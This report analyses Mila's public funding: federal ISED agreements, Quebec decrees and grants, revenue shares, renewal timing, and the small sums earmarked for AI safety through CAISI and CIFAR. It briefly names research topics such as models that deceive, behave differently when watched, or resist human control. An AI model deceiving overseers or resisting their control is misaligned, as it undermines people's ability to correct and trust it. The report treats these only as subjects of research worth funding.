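Under the $28 million agreement, the easiest way to fund safety research is to work with a partner that has a safety problem. A bank might want to know whether its lending model discriminates, or a hospital might need a diagnostic tool that fails less often on unusual patients. Mila could count either project as helping an organization use AI. One purpose of the wider programme is to encourage responsible AI, based on "human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". That wording covers fairness quite well but doesn't mention severe harm from advanced systems. Responsible AI also isn't among the five results ISED expects from Mila.

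Narrow safety research is harder to fund under the agreement. An AI developer could ask Mila to help detect deceptive behaviour in its models, which would plausibly make the developer better able to build AI. LawZero might qualify as a partner, since it is a non-profit developing an AI system. But the register contains no sign that Mila has used the agreement this way, and ISED might well object to paying Mila to help an organization that Mila incubated. The bigger problem is that the partner's needs shape the research. Most businesses want AI that works reliably in their own products. Few would ask for a study of how AI systems much more capable than today's might resist human control, and without a partner Mila would struggle to charge that study to the agreement.

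The startup money has a similar limit. Research with no likely customers couldn't compete for a founder-in-residence post or for the Venture Scientist Fund, though a company that sells tools for testing AI models could be a good candidate for either.

The computing agreement is the most useful of the direct agreements for narrow safety work, because its wording doesn't restrict what researchers study. A student who looks inside models for signs of deception needs many of the same machines as one who is trying to make models faster. But the agreement pays for equipment and related services, so funding for the student's stipend and the supervisor's time has to come from somewhere else, such as a CIFAR chair. The agreement also doesn't reserve any computing time for safety work.

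The open-source contract could help or harm AI safety. The package is supposed to include security and access controls, which are safety work in the broad sense, and Mila could reasonably argue that businesses also need to know which open models behave badly before they install one. Open models also help safety researchers, because they can examine the models' internals directly. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. Software that makes these models easier to run would help careless and malicious users as well as small manufacturers. If the final contract pays for testing models for dangerous behaviour, it could support a safety team at Mila for several years. If it pays only for standards and installation, the researchers Mila has assigned to the project will have less time for other work.

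## Quebec government grants to Mila

Quebec's grants seem to leave Mila more freedom than Mila's direct federal agreements do. Ottawa pays Mila for computers and work with businesses, while Quebec's 2019 and 2023 decrees both list Mila's "fonctionnement", or general operations, among their purposes. Quebec is therefore probably Mila's largest public source of core funding.

| Date | Amount ($ million) | Period | Yearly average ($ million) |
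|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 pledge | Up to 80 | Five years | Up to 16 |
| 2023 grant | Up to 21 | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | Up to 7 |
| March 2025 budget | 22 | Two years | 11 |
| February 2026 grant | 36 | No period given | 18 over two years, 7.2 over five |

The last two amounts may overlap, so adding up the column could count some of the money twice.

### The first five years

Quebec's March 2017 budget set aside $100 million over five years for an AI cluster in Montreal, the same month the federal budget started the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The province then pledged up to $80 million to Mila over five years starting in 2018, according to BetaKit. Some of the $80 million probably came from the $100 million.

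A large part of the pledge seems to have come early. On March 27, 2019, four days before the end of the 2018–19 fiscal year, Quebec's cabinet authorised up to $32.5 million for Mila for that year in decree 302-2019. The decree printed just before it, *Décret 301-2019* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2019), authorised up to $35 million the same day for IVADO Labs, a non-profit that develops AI for industry.

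If the $32.5 million counted towards the pledge, Quebec authorised 41% of the maximum for a single year. Mila could hardly have spent that much in four days, so the grant must have paid for later years, costs that Mila had already incurred, or both.

Some of those costs may have been one-time. Mila was then moving into new premises in a converted textile factory, which Research Money's *Strategy for the Development of Quebec’s Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* calls "giant". But the decree doesn't mention a building. It lists the purposes as Mila's operations and the development of the AI cluster, which could cover rent and furniture as well as salaries.

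### $7 million a year

The next grant was smaller and more regular. A decree of March 22, 2023 authorised up to $21 million over three fiscal years, with a maximum of $7 million in each (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023). The money was for Mila's operations and for a project to build up a network of university research and train new AI specialists.

The grant came from the SQRI2, Quebec's research and innovation investment strategy for 2022 to 2027. *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), from the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, describes the strategy as worth more than $7.5 billion over five years, including $125 million to continue the province's work on AI. If Mila's $21 million came out of that $125 million, it was about a sixth of that amount. Much of the $7.5 billion may not have been new money, because a decree on another grant in the same issue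 of the Gazette says that the 2022–23 budget plan provided an additional $1.3 billion for the strategy.

Mila's July 2025 registration in the IJF database lists $7,244,000 from the ministry. Most of this was probably the last $7 million instalment, so Quebec seems to have paid the full amount in at least one year. The other $244,000 exceeds the decree's limit for that year and probably came from a smaller grant.

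On paper, Quebec's annual support fell by 56%, from $16 million to $7 million. The actual drop could have been much smaller, because the $80 million pledge was a ceiling and Mila may have received less. In the extreme and unlikely case that Mila received only the $32.5 million from the pledge, it would have averaged $6.5 million a year, and the 2023 grant would have been a slight increase.

The two grant periods may also overlap. If the old grant's five fiscal years started with 2018–19, they ended with 2022–23, the first year of the new grant. Mila might have received money from both grants that year, or the new grant might have replaced the last part of the old one.

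Start-up costs also complicate the comparison. An institute that has finished fitting out its offices needs less money to do the same research, so a smaller grant needn't mean less science. But the number of student researchers at Mila rose by about half between 2021 and 2025, while the $7 million maximum stayed the same for all three years, so provincial money per student almost certainly fell during the 2023 grant.

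Some Quebec funding goes to resources that Mila's researchers use rather than to Mila itself. For example, these grants don't include Quebec's contribution to the TamIA cluster.

### How Quebec approves a grant

A Quebec ministry needs cabinet approval to award a grant of $1 million or more. The 2023 decree sets out the process, which for Mila works roughly like this:

1. The minister recommends the grant to cabinet and attaches a draft agreement.
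2. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees spending, makes its own recommendation.
3. Cabinet issues a decree that authorises a maximum amount for each fiscal year.
4. The minister and Mila sign an agreement that has to be substantially the same as the draft.
5. The ministry pays Mila under the terms of the agreement.

A decree goes further than an announcement because it allows the minister to spend up to a certain amount, but only the agreement commits the province to pay. The agreement also sets the conditions, which would normally include payment dates and reports on how Mila has used the money. The Gazette printed the 2023 decree without the draft agreement, so the published text gives the grant's general purpose but not what Mila had to deliver.

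The rule applies to promises as well as awards, so a Quebec minister who publicly promises Mila $36 million should already have cabinet's approval. In 2023, cabinet approved the grant on March 22, the minister announced it on April 12, and the Gazette published the decree a week later. Ottawa, by contrast, announced the open-source money while it was still negotiating. A Quebec minister's funding announcement is therefore somewhat more reliable than a federal one, unless the money is only a line in a budget.

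Approval can come very late, though. Cabinet approved the 2023 grant with nine days left in the first of its three fiscal years, so Mila had to get through nearly all of 2022–23 on money from the first grant, other income, or the expectation that the province would eventually pay. A large institute can probably manage that, but it would be harder for a new safety team with no reserves, because the institute would have to hire people before it had the money for their salaries.

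### The $36 million

The 2023 grant expired on March 31, 2025. Six days earlier, Quebec's budget had promised to continue funding Mila, with $22 million over two years for partnerships to deploy and adopt AI. Aéro Montréal's *Note récapitulative* (2025), the aerospace industry group's summary of the budget for its sector, lists this funding. Jean Boulet, the economy minister, announced $36 million at Mila's headquarters on February 27, 2026, eleven months after the 2023 grant expired.

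Mila's announcement doesn't give a period for the money, and neither does BetaKit's report. The decree for the grant should, since both earlier ones did. The yearly rate depends entirely on the period:

| Length of the grant | Yearly average ($ million) | Change from $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18 | +157% |
| Three years | 12 | +71% |
| Four years | 9 | +29% |
| Five years | 7.2 | +3% |

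There's a decent case that the $36 million covers two years. The money comes from the SQRI2, which ends in 2027, and the two fiscal years after the previous grant were 2025–26 and 2026–27. The $22 million in the March 2025 budget also covered two years. If it is part of the $36 million, the remaining $14 million equals two more years at the old rate of $7 million a year. Quebec would then have renewed the old grant and added $11 million a year for work with businesses. The sums fit, but that may be a coincidence.

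The other evidence favours a longer period. The 2023 grant lasted three years, and $18 million a year would exceed the average under the original $80 million pledge, even if Quebec had paid that pledge in full. A government that had more than doubled its yearly support would probably have mentioned it. Boulet instead spoke of making choices "to preserve our strengths", which sounds more like a renewal than a big increase. A strategy that ends in 2027 may also be able to fund a grant that runs past that year, as happens with CIFAR's chairs at the federal level.

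Three years, or $12 million a year, is a reasonable middle estimate, but the case for it isn't strong. It's clearer that the yearly rate has probably stopped falling, because the grant would have to last more than five years to average less than $7 million a year. It would have to last no more than two years and three months to match the first pledge's maximum of $16 million a year.

The $22 million could also be separate from the $36 million, in which case Quebec would have announced $58 million for Mila since March 2025. BetaKit called the $36 million "fresh funding", but journalists often use that phrase for money already promised in a budget. Until the ministry's accounts or the agreement show two grants, it's safer to count only the $36 million.

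In either case, the money is part of a strategy in its final year, and whichever government took office after the October 2026 provincial election will write the next one.

### Quebec's other institutes, and Alberta's

Mila gets far more from the province than similar organizations do. IVADO, a research consortium based at the Université de Montréal, has four partner universities and schools and covers AI across many disciplines. In May 2024 Quebec gave it $8 million until 2026 for operations and research programmes, according to a government press release on CNW. That is about $4 million a year if it covers two years. Université Laval (2026) announced $2 million over two years for its Institute Intelligence and Data on April 10, 2026, six weeks after Mila's grant. Even at the lowest plausible estimate of its annual funding, Mila receives about seven times as much per year as the Laval institute.

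Alberta has recently been more generous than Quebec. *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province announced the grant in July 2026. If both grants last five years, Amii would receive $10 million a year and Mila $7.2 million. If both last three years, the figures would be $16.7 million and $12 million. Amii would receive more per year unless its grant lasts at least 39% longer than Mila's. The gap is wider per resident, since Quebec has nearly twice as many people as Alberta.

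Alberta's aims are at least as practical as Quebec's. The province wants the research to lead to shorter wait times, new jobs and intellectual property that stays in Alberta. So the larger grant isn't a sign that Alberta is more interested in basic research, let alone safety.

Quebec also supports research contracts through its tax system. The March 2025 budget created a refundable tax credit for companies that do research and development in the province. The credit is 30% of the first $1 million of eligible spending above a threshold, and 20% of the rest. Half the value of a contract with an outside research organization can count as eligible spending. Suppose a company pays Mila $400,000 to develop a forecasting system, and its other spending is already above the threshold but has used little of the first $1 million. If Mila qualifies as a research centre, $200,000 of the contract counts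 and the company gets $60,000 back. Mila would record $400,000 of private income, although the province had in effect paid 15% of it.

### What the grants are for

Quebec's stated reasons for funding Mila have multiplied since 2019. Decrees and press releases do different jobs, however, so it helps to keep them apart:

| Purpose | 2019 decree | 2023 decree | 2023 press release | 2026 announcement |
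|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila's operations or general activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University research and talent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business use of AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical and responsible AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security and defence | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI safety | No | No | No | No |

The headline of the 2023 press release describes the $21 million as funding for "ethical and responsible" research. The decree that authorised the money doesn't mention ethics or responsibility, though the agreement might. If it doesn't, the headline described what the government hoped Mila would do with a fairly general grant. BetaKit's *Mila secures $21 million from Québec government to support ethical AI research* followed the release and described the money as support for "socially beneficial AI".

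When ministers do bring up responsible AI, they tend to give an economic reason. In 2023 Pierre Fitzgibbon, then the economy minister, called it essential for getting people to accept AI and companies to use it. In the 2026 announcement, Valérie Pisano said that putting people and ethics first would make responsible AI "a unique competitive advantage". These arguments work well for research on fairness or privacy, since a hospital or a bank can lose customers' trust over either. They work less well for narrow safety research, which wouldn't give Quebec companies much of an advantage because everyone would benefit.

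In 2023, when he was still Mila's scientific director, Bengio gave his own reasons for the grant. He mentioned pandemics, health and climate change, and said Mila was working on the governance and ethics of AI. He didn't mention severe harm from advanced systems, at least in the quotation the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie published.

Defence first appears in the 2026 announcement, as an industry that will benefit from Mila's graduates, along with aerospace, life sciences and quantum technology. The announcement doesn't say that Mila will do military research. "Security" here also refers to the defence industry, not to AI safety.

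The ministry sometimes funds projects whose stated aims are closer to safety. Under the same SQRI2, it gave $11.1 million to 15 projects in AI and quantum technology, an average of about $737,000 each. CNW's *Plus de 11 M$ pour soutenir l'intelligence artificielle québécoise* lists the development and sale of trustworthy AI among their aims. Trustworthy AI is safety in the broad sense at best, and the call was for solutions that companies and other organizations could use.

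Mila's general grant is less explicit but may be more useful for narrow safety research. Suppose Mila wanted three engineers to test whether AI models behave differently when they detect that someone is watching. The engineers wouldn't need a business partner to count as part of Mila's operations, and they could also help train students. The 2023 decree wouldn't rule them out, although the agreement could. But the grant also has to cover Mila's other running costs.

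## What share of Mila's income is public and how stable it has been

Governments seem to have supplied between 62% and 70% of Mila's income in 2024–25. The revenue chart in Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* divides $57.2 million into five categories. The largest, at $35.7 million (62.5%), is almost certainly government grants, because the second largest, at $12.9 million, is less than the $21.2 million that Mila's lobbying registration attributes to governments and CIFAR.

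| Source of income, 2024–25 | Share | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | 62.5% | 35.7 |
| Industry contracts (probably) | 22.5% | 12.9 |
| Leasing, past contributions to buildings and equipment, and other income | 15.0% | 8.6 |
| Total | 100% | 57.2 |

Contributions for buildings and equipment make up at most 7.9% of income. If governments paid for most of those assets, the public share is nearly 70%.

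Donations probably fall under other income. Mila secured nearly $2 million in donations over the year for Bengio's work on AI safety and policy, equal to about 3.5% of its revenue.

Some of the industry income also depends on governments. Mila used money from the National Research Council to advise more than 40 smaller firms, and it offers startups subsidized research help. Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* includes a power-line inspection project for Hydro-Québec, which the province owns.

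The lobbying registration doesn't account for $14.5 million of the $35.7 million in grants. A difference in dates probably doesn't explain the gap. Federal lobbying registrations normally cover an organization's last completed financial year, which for a filing in July 2025 would be 2024–25. The $7.2 million from Quebec is also close to the $7 million maximum the province had set for that year.

Mila may count some grants as income in a later year than it receives them, which could explain part of the difference. Public money may also reach Mila through organizations that the registration doesn't list. For example, IVADO won a seven-year, $125 million federal grant for research on robust and responsible AI, and Mila's *Impact 2022-2023* describes Mila as a major partner in that work. If IVADO or a university passed on some of the grant, Mila might record it as a government grant without naming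 it in the registration. However, Mila does list CIFAR, which isn't a government body either.

Mila's impact reports don't break the grants down by funder, so they can't settle where the $14.5 million came from.

### From mostly provincial to mostly federal

Of the $21.2 million in the IJF database, 65% is federal if everything from CIFAR counts as federal money. Quebec's share is 34%, and the City of Montreal's is about half a percent.

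Bengio once gave a parliamentary committee almost exactly the opposite split, with two thirds of the investment in Mila coming from the province and one third from the federal government, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He credited a "relatively visionary" Quebec government that decided to "double down" on the federal strategy. The testimony probably dates from 2022, since it comes from the 22nd meeting of a committee in the Parliament that opened in November 2021.

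His ratio follows from the funding pledged in that period. Quebec had pledged up to $80 million over five years. A third of the federal strategy's first $125 million would be about $42 million, also over five years. On those figures, Quebec's share of the combined total is 66%.

Payments must have been smaller or less regular than the promises. The two sums together average more than $24 million a year, but Mila's entire revenue in 2020–21 was $22.9 million, including what it earned from companies and tenants. Some of the federal money may have gone directly to universities for the chairs, and Quebec may not have paid its maximum. The 2:1 ratio could still be right if both governments' payments to Mila fell short by a similar proportion.

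Two changes then reversed the ratio. Quebec's support fell from a maximum of $16 million a year to about $7 million, and ISED began paying Mila directly to help organizations use AI. Either change alone would have left the two governments roughly even:

| Scenario | Quebec ($ million a year) | Federal ($ million a year) | Quebec's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original promises | 16.0 | 8.3 | 66% |
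| Only Quebec's funding changes | 7.2 | 8.3 | 46% |
| Only federal funding changes | 16.0 | 13.9 | 54% |
| Both change, as in the registration | 7.2 | 13.9 | 34% |

The first row counts money promised and the last counts money received, so the real shift may have been smaller. The unexplained $14.5 million is a bigger problem, because Quebec would still have supplied 61% of Mila's government grants in 2024–25 if all of it came from the province, but only 20% if none did. The large research grants that Mila shares with other institutions, such as IVADO's, are mostly federal, so a federal majority is more likely, though the reversal is less certain than it appears from the registration.

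If this change did happen, Mila has become less dependent on Quebec but has lost some freedom over how it uses its funding. The province's first pledge, at its maximum, would have equalled 70% of Mila's revenue in 2020–21. The $7.2 million in the registration equalled 13% of revenue in 2024–25. Mila could therefore survive the loss of its provincial grant more easily than before, but that grant most clearly covers its general operations. The federal money, which has grown over the same period, comes with a list of business projects to deliver.

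Quebec's share may have changed again since then. Mila's federal computing agreement began in April 2025 and averages $4.9 million a year. Quebec's new $36 million grant would make up about 28% of the government total if it covers five years and 49% if it covers two, assuming CIFAR and ISED's business programme keep paying at the same rate as in the registration.

### Growth and inflation

Mila's revenue was two and a half times as high in 2024–25 as in 2020–21. The figures below come from Mila's *Impact Report 2020-21*, *Impact Report 2021-22* and the two later reports. The data omit 2022–23, and each amount is rounded separately. The last column uses approximate changes in Statistics Canada's consumer price index, which rose by about 18% over the period.

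| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) | Revenue in 2024–25 prices ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 2021–22 | 31.1 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 2023–24 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 4.5 | 57 |
| 2024–25 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 2.4 | 57 |

After inflation, revenue slightly more than doubled. Most of the growth came between 2021–22 and 2023–24, and there was almost none in the last year. The number of professors grew faster than revenue, from 87 in late 2021 to 197 four years later, so revenue per professor fell from about $310,000 to $290,000 in constant prices. This suggests that the added revenue went into expanding Mila rather than increasing the funding per professor. It doesn't mean that professors took pay cuts, because universities pay most of their salaries.

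Mila's revenue rose by $24 million in the two years after 2021–22, and its government agreements explain little of that increase. ISED's new business agreement pays about $5 million or $6 million a year, and Quebec's 2023 grant replaced an older and probably larger one. The rest must have come from companies, from research grants that reached Mila by other routes, or from money that Mila had received earlier and only then counted as income. Mila valued its work on AI adoption at close to $20 million in 2023–24, though that may include projects ISED paid for.

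Grants with a fixed yearly amount lose more to inflation. Quebec's $7 million a year lost about 5% of its buying power between the first and third years of the 2023 grant, so the province would have had to pay about $7.4 million in 2024–25 to match what it gave in 2022–23. If the new $36 million covers five years, it averages $7.2 million a year, which is a small increase in dollars but a small cut after inflation.

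Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* covers the year Mila waited eleven months for a new Quebec grant, so it's the obvious place to check whether revenue dipped.

### When each stream ends

Much of Mila's public funding comes up for renewal at about the same time, in March 2027.

| Funding | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's 2023 grant | 3 years | March 2025 |
| National Research Council agreement | 2 years | March 2026 |
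| ISED business agreement | 6 years, including a 1-year extension | March 2027 |
| Quebec's innovation strategy, the source of the $36 million | 5 years | 2027 |
| ISED computing agreement | 4 years | March 2029 |
| CIFAR's money from the 2021 budget | 10 years | March 2031 |
| Chairs that CIFAR awarded or renewed in 2026 | 5 years each | 2031 |

In the year the registration covers, ISED's business programme and Quebec's ministry together paid Mila $13.1 million, or 23% of its total revenue. Some of the older CIFAR chairs could start to expire in March 2027. Quebec's grant may continue after the strategy that funds it ends.

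Hemmadi writes that the institutes' business funding expires in March 2026, when Mila's agreement was due to end before ISED extended it by one year.

The table leaves out the money the federal government has promised for open-source AI and Mila's share of the $130 million in AI for All, because neither has a fixed end date without a contract.

Mila's deadline for students seeking a supervisor for autumn 2027 is December 1, 2026. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who starts in September 2027 would probably finish around 2032. ISED's business agreement would end before the student arrived, unless the government extends it again, and the computing agreement would end in the middle of the student's second year. Even a chair that CIFAR awarded to the supervisor in October 2026 would run out about a year before the student finished.

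Research funders everywhere have this problem, and supervisors deal with it by combining several grants and expecting to renew some of them. A professor can usually move a student from one grant to another, but Mila can move a team of engineers less easily, because the money that pays them may be tied to business projects or equipment.

### Late renewals and extensions

Quebec has renewed Mila's funding late twice, in 2023 and 2026. The 2026 renewal was announced eleven months after the previous grant ended.

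At the old rate of $7 million a year, those eleven months come to about $6.4 million. Mila could probably cover that for a while. Its surpluses in the four years with published totals add up to $12.6 million, or a little under three months of spending at the 2024–25 rate. But Mila may already have spent some of that money on equipment, or some may have conditions attached, and its reports don't give the size of its reserves.

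The gap may also have been only a delay in payment. Quebec's 2023 grant covered a year that was nearly over, and the 2026 grant might likewise cover costs from April 2025 onwards. Mila would then have lost no money, though it had to plan for most of a year without knowing the grant would come.

None of this seems to have led to staff cuts, at least in the years Mila's impact reports describe. The number of employees rose from 60 to 71 in the year covered by the 2020–21 report, and to 105 a year later. Mila also added professors every year through 2025, although their jobs depend mainly on universities.

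Ottawa has a better record with its existing agreements. ISED extended the business agreement more than a year before it was due to end. The National Research Council extended its current agreement with Mila by a year, and the Government of Canada register shows that it had done the same with an earlier one. The two National Research Council agreements are very small, but they fit a pattern of officials extending contracts they already have.

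New federal money has come more slowly. Solomon said the government was updating the AI strategy two years ahead of schedule, but the new strategy came out after the institutes' recruiting money had run out. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for Solomon, gave the end of 2025 as the target for the new strategy. By January 2026, the target was the end of March, and the government published the strategy in June.

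The same briefing notes list "predictable long-term funding" among the needs of Canada's AI research institutions. The department therefore knew about the problem while the institutes were waiting for an answer to their July 2025 proposal.

Timing was part of the case for that proposal. CIFAR and the institutes wanted a larger chairs programme to give researchers "pause in considering aggressive international offers". A researcher with an offer from abroad can't wait long for a government to finish a consultation, so money that arrives a year late may be worth much less than the same amount on time.

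For the business programmes, the institutes cited results instead. They reported that 1,856 firms had taken part and contributed $37 million of their own money, and that three quarters of the firms had saved money or improved their operations. These are the institutes' own figures, and firms that join a subsidized programme may be inclined to speak well of it. Still, finance ministries like this kind of evidence, and safety researchers have nothing similar to offer, because a project that makes a future accident less likely can't show savings at the end of the year.

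The institutes got more commercialization money than they had asked for and a promise of more chairs. The strategy doesn't set aside money for the institutes by name for the other two items in the proposal, a venture fund and administration.

### Spending cuts and elections

A recipient can lose federal money even after signing an agreement. The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment at universities and other institutions, had a 2019 contribution agreement, the same type of contract that Mila has with ISED. In 2023 it asked to move money into later years, but the federal Treasury Board refused. The foundation lost $101.3 million, according to its *Addendum relatif au plan directeur 2024-2025* (2024). It lost another $11.4 million a year from 2025–26 because of spending cuts in the 2023 federal budget.

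The foundation responded by paying institutions faster. It asked the government for $549 million for 2024–25 instead of the planned $483 million, so that less would be left for the government to take back.

Mila's risk is probably smaller, because the national AI institutes have spent their ISED money on schedule. But a new safety team would be at more risk than Mila as a whole, since it would probably still be hiring in its first year and have unspent money. Spending on schedule also doesn't rule out a cut, since the second cut had nothing to do with slow spending.

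Elections are a different kind of risk, but Quebec's funding has already continued through one change of governing party. A Liberal government set aside the original money for Montreal's AI cluster in 2017. The Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ) won the October 2018 election, and five months later its cabinet authorised up to $32.5 million for Mila in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 302-2019* (2019). The CAQ may have been honouring an earlier promise then, but it chose to renew the funding in 2023 and again in 2026.

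Under the CAQ, the minister responsible for innovation changed often. BetaKit names three who had handled the province's innovation strategy before Jean Boulet announced the $36 million, so Mila has dealt with at least four since 2022. When Boulet made the announcement, Premier François Legault was leaving office and one of the earlier ministers, Christine Fréchette, was running to replace him as party leader. It's a good sign for Mila that the money arrived during this turnover, although governments like to make announcements in an election year.

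The next provincial election was due in October 2026, and the innovation strategy ends in 2027, so the government elected then will have little time to write a new strategy. If it takes as long over Mila's grant as its predecessor did in 2025, Mila could have another funding gap of most of a year.

The Liberals started the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 and have been in power since, so federal funding has never gone through a change of governing party. Mark Carney kept the strategy going after replacing Justin Trudeau as prime minister, but a government led by another party might see it as a Liberal project or want its own. This risk is arguably larger than the one in Quebec, because about two thirds of the money in Mila's registration is federal.

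### Renewal is not the same as stability

There is a good case that Mila's public funding is stable. Both governments have supported it continuously, or nearly so, since 2017 and 2018. Its revenue rose every year in the series, through a pandemic and a period of high inflation. CIFAR renewed the chairs of 13 Mila professors in 2023–24 and 14 in 2024–25, so five-year awards often last longer. Governments would also find it awkward to close an institute they regularly present to foreign leaders as a national success.

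This argument works for the institute as a whole but is less convincing for particular kinds of research. Mila's sources of money have kept changing while the total has risen. The maximum that Quebec offered fell, and federal support grew, first for business projects and then for computers. The next large sum is likely to be for open-source AI. Each new agreement adds to Mila's total funding but doesn't necessarily pay for the same work as an older one.

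The chairs show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Mila had 48 in October 2021, or 44% of the national total, and 53 in 2023 by its own count. The programme has been renewed and enlarged nationally, and Mila now has at least 45 chairs, or about 30% of the total. Its number of professors has more than doubled since 2021, so a professor at Mila is much less likely to hold a chair than five years ago.

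If Mila had hired five safety engineers in April 2022 and paid them from Quebec's general grant, the team would have had to start before cabinet approved the money, and then wait through most of 2025–26 for the next grant. If managers had then decided to pay the engineers from the federal business agreement instead, the team would have needed to find companies that wanted its help. Mila as a whole would have had more money and more staff each year, but the engineers could still have ended up doing different work.

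An institute can protect a team from this by keeping reserves or by giving the team priority when general funding is short. Mila may well be willing to do that for safety research, given its founder's views. But the decision would be Mila's, and Mila would have to make it again each time a grant ended.

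## How much public money is earmarked for safety

Ottawa has announced $100 million for AI safety through CAISI since 2024, and CIFAR has published awards worth about $4.2 million from its part of that money. Mila's researchers share in six of those awards, and their portion is roughly $390,000. Quebec's published decrees and announcements don't reserve anything for AI safety at Mila.

If Mila had paid the imagined team of safety engineers with money earmarked for safety, it couldn't have moved them to business projects, at least until the funding agreement ended.

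### Two announcements of $50 million

The federal government announced the first $50 million for safety on April 7, 2024, along with $350 million for AI adoption and $2 billion for computing, according to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024). The safety money was about 2% of the total.

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) announces an initial budget of $50 million over five years for CAISI. Under CAISI, CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, for example on cybersecurity.

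CIFAR's part is $27 million, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. The Government of Canada register has the signed agreement, which runs from November 8, 2024 to March 31, 2029. ISED expects new knowledge about safety, trained researchers and resources for policy makers in return. No business has to adopt anything, which makes this agreement very different from Mila's own one with ISED. (The stated purpose of the wider programme does still include "commercialisation, and adoption and deployment".)

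In June 2026, the federal government promised $50 million in its AI for All strategy to "expand the capabilities" of CAISI. This is almost certainly in addition to the money it had promised CAISI earlier, because it had already committed more than half of that to CIFAR. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, lists the $50 million among top-ups to existing programmes. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail article, describes the strategy's $2.3 billion as new spending.

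| Money for CAISI | Amount ($ million) | Status | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum: CIFAR's research programme | 27 | Committed | November 2024 to March 2029 |
| First sum: ISED's office and the National Research Council | 23 (by subtraction) | Announced | Five years |
| Second sum | 50 | Announced | None given |

It's unclear how much CAISI will grow, because the second sum has no stated period. If it covers five years from 2026–27, CAISI's average budget doubles to $20 million a year until 2029. If it is mainly meant to keep CAISI open for another five years after 2029, the average stays at $10 million a year.

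The government hasn't published a breakdown of this money either. Under the strategy, it is for tracking new risks, doing technical research and evaluating AI models. Only the research money would obviously pay for work at universities. If the government divides the second sum like the first, CIFAR will get another $27 million, but the emphasis on evaluation suggests that the government's own staff will get a larger share. In October 2026, for example, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with the United Kingdom, and the two countries agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists no funding for the partnership.

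The $50 million is for CAISI, and the three national institutes have no guaranteed share, although BetaKit described the strategy as a boost for their safety research. The largest federal sum for safety in Montreal, the $150 million reported in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026), is for LawZero rather than Mila.

### What CIFAR has funded

CIFAR had announced four rounds of safety awards by the end of March 2026:

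| Round | Announced | Awards | Value of each | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 for one year | 1.00 |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 over two years | 1.40 |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 for one year | 0.66 |
| Catalyst Projects on society and AI safety | March 2026 | 8 | Up to $140,000 over two years | Up to 1.12 |
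| Total | | 24 | | About 4.2 |

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists the programme's 2025 awards as $2.4 million for 12 projects, which matches the first two rows. The $140,000 is the maximum in the call for proposals. Eight awards of that size would total $1.12 million, consistent with CIFAR's description of the round as "over $1M".

A council advises CIFAR on the programme. It includes independent experts and representatives of CIFAR and the National Research Council, and it draws on the three institutes. The programme's two directors are Catherine Régis, of the Université de Montréal and Mila, and Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

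For the March 2026 round, the council and outside experts scored proposals on five criteria, set out in CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025). Potential impact on society counted for 35%, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. The lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities with a post at a Canadian university. Projects could spend up to 20% of their costs on computing, to a maximum of $14,000 a year. That is probably enough for a survey experiment with a chatbot, but it would cover little of the cost of research that involves training large models.

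CIFAR's long list of priorities includes AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, fake content, safer design and the oversight of risk. CIFAR also promises to address short-term and long-term risks from the most advanced systems. But in February 2025 the directors chose to start the programme with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

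The two largest awards went to CIFAR Solution Networks. One is building a free tool that helps courts spot AI-generated evidence. The other is working on Nigerian Pidgin, which AI models often mistake for offensive language, so speakers may have their posts removed from social media. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) lists the members of both teams, and none has a Mila affiliation. The two projects are useful and together account for a third of the known award money, but they are safety research only in the broad sense.

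The published awards come to about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million, although two of the agreement's five fiscal years had ended by March 2026. CIFAR may be behind schedule. It may also be paying for things it doesn't announce as awards, such as meetings, administration and safety teams at the institutes.

There are some signs of the last of these. Davidson's review of 2025 lists Mila's AI Safety studio among the projects "awarded" that year, but the Catalyst Grants and Solution Networks already account for the full $2.4 million. Amii set up a five-person safety team, and *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes Amii as a key partner of CIFAR's programme. If CIFAR paid for a five-person team at Mila, at an assumed $120,000 per person a year, Mila would get $600,000 a year, more than its researchers' share of all the published awards.

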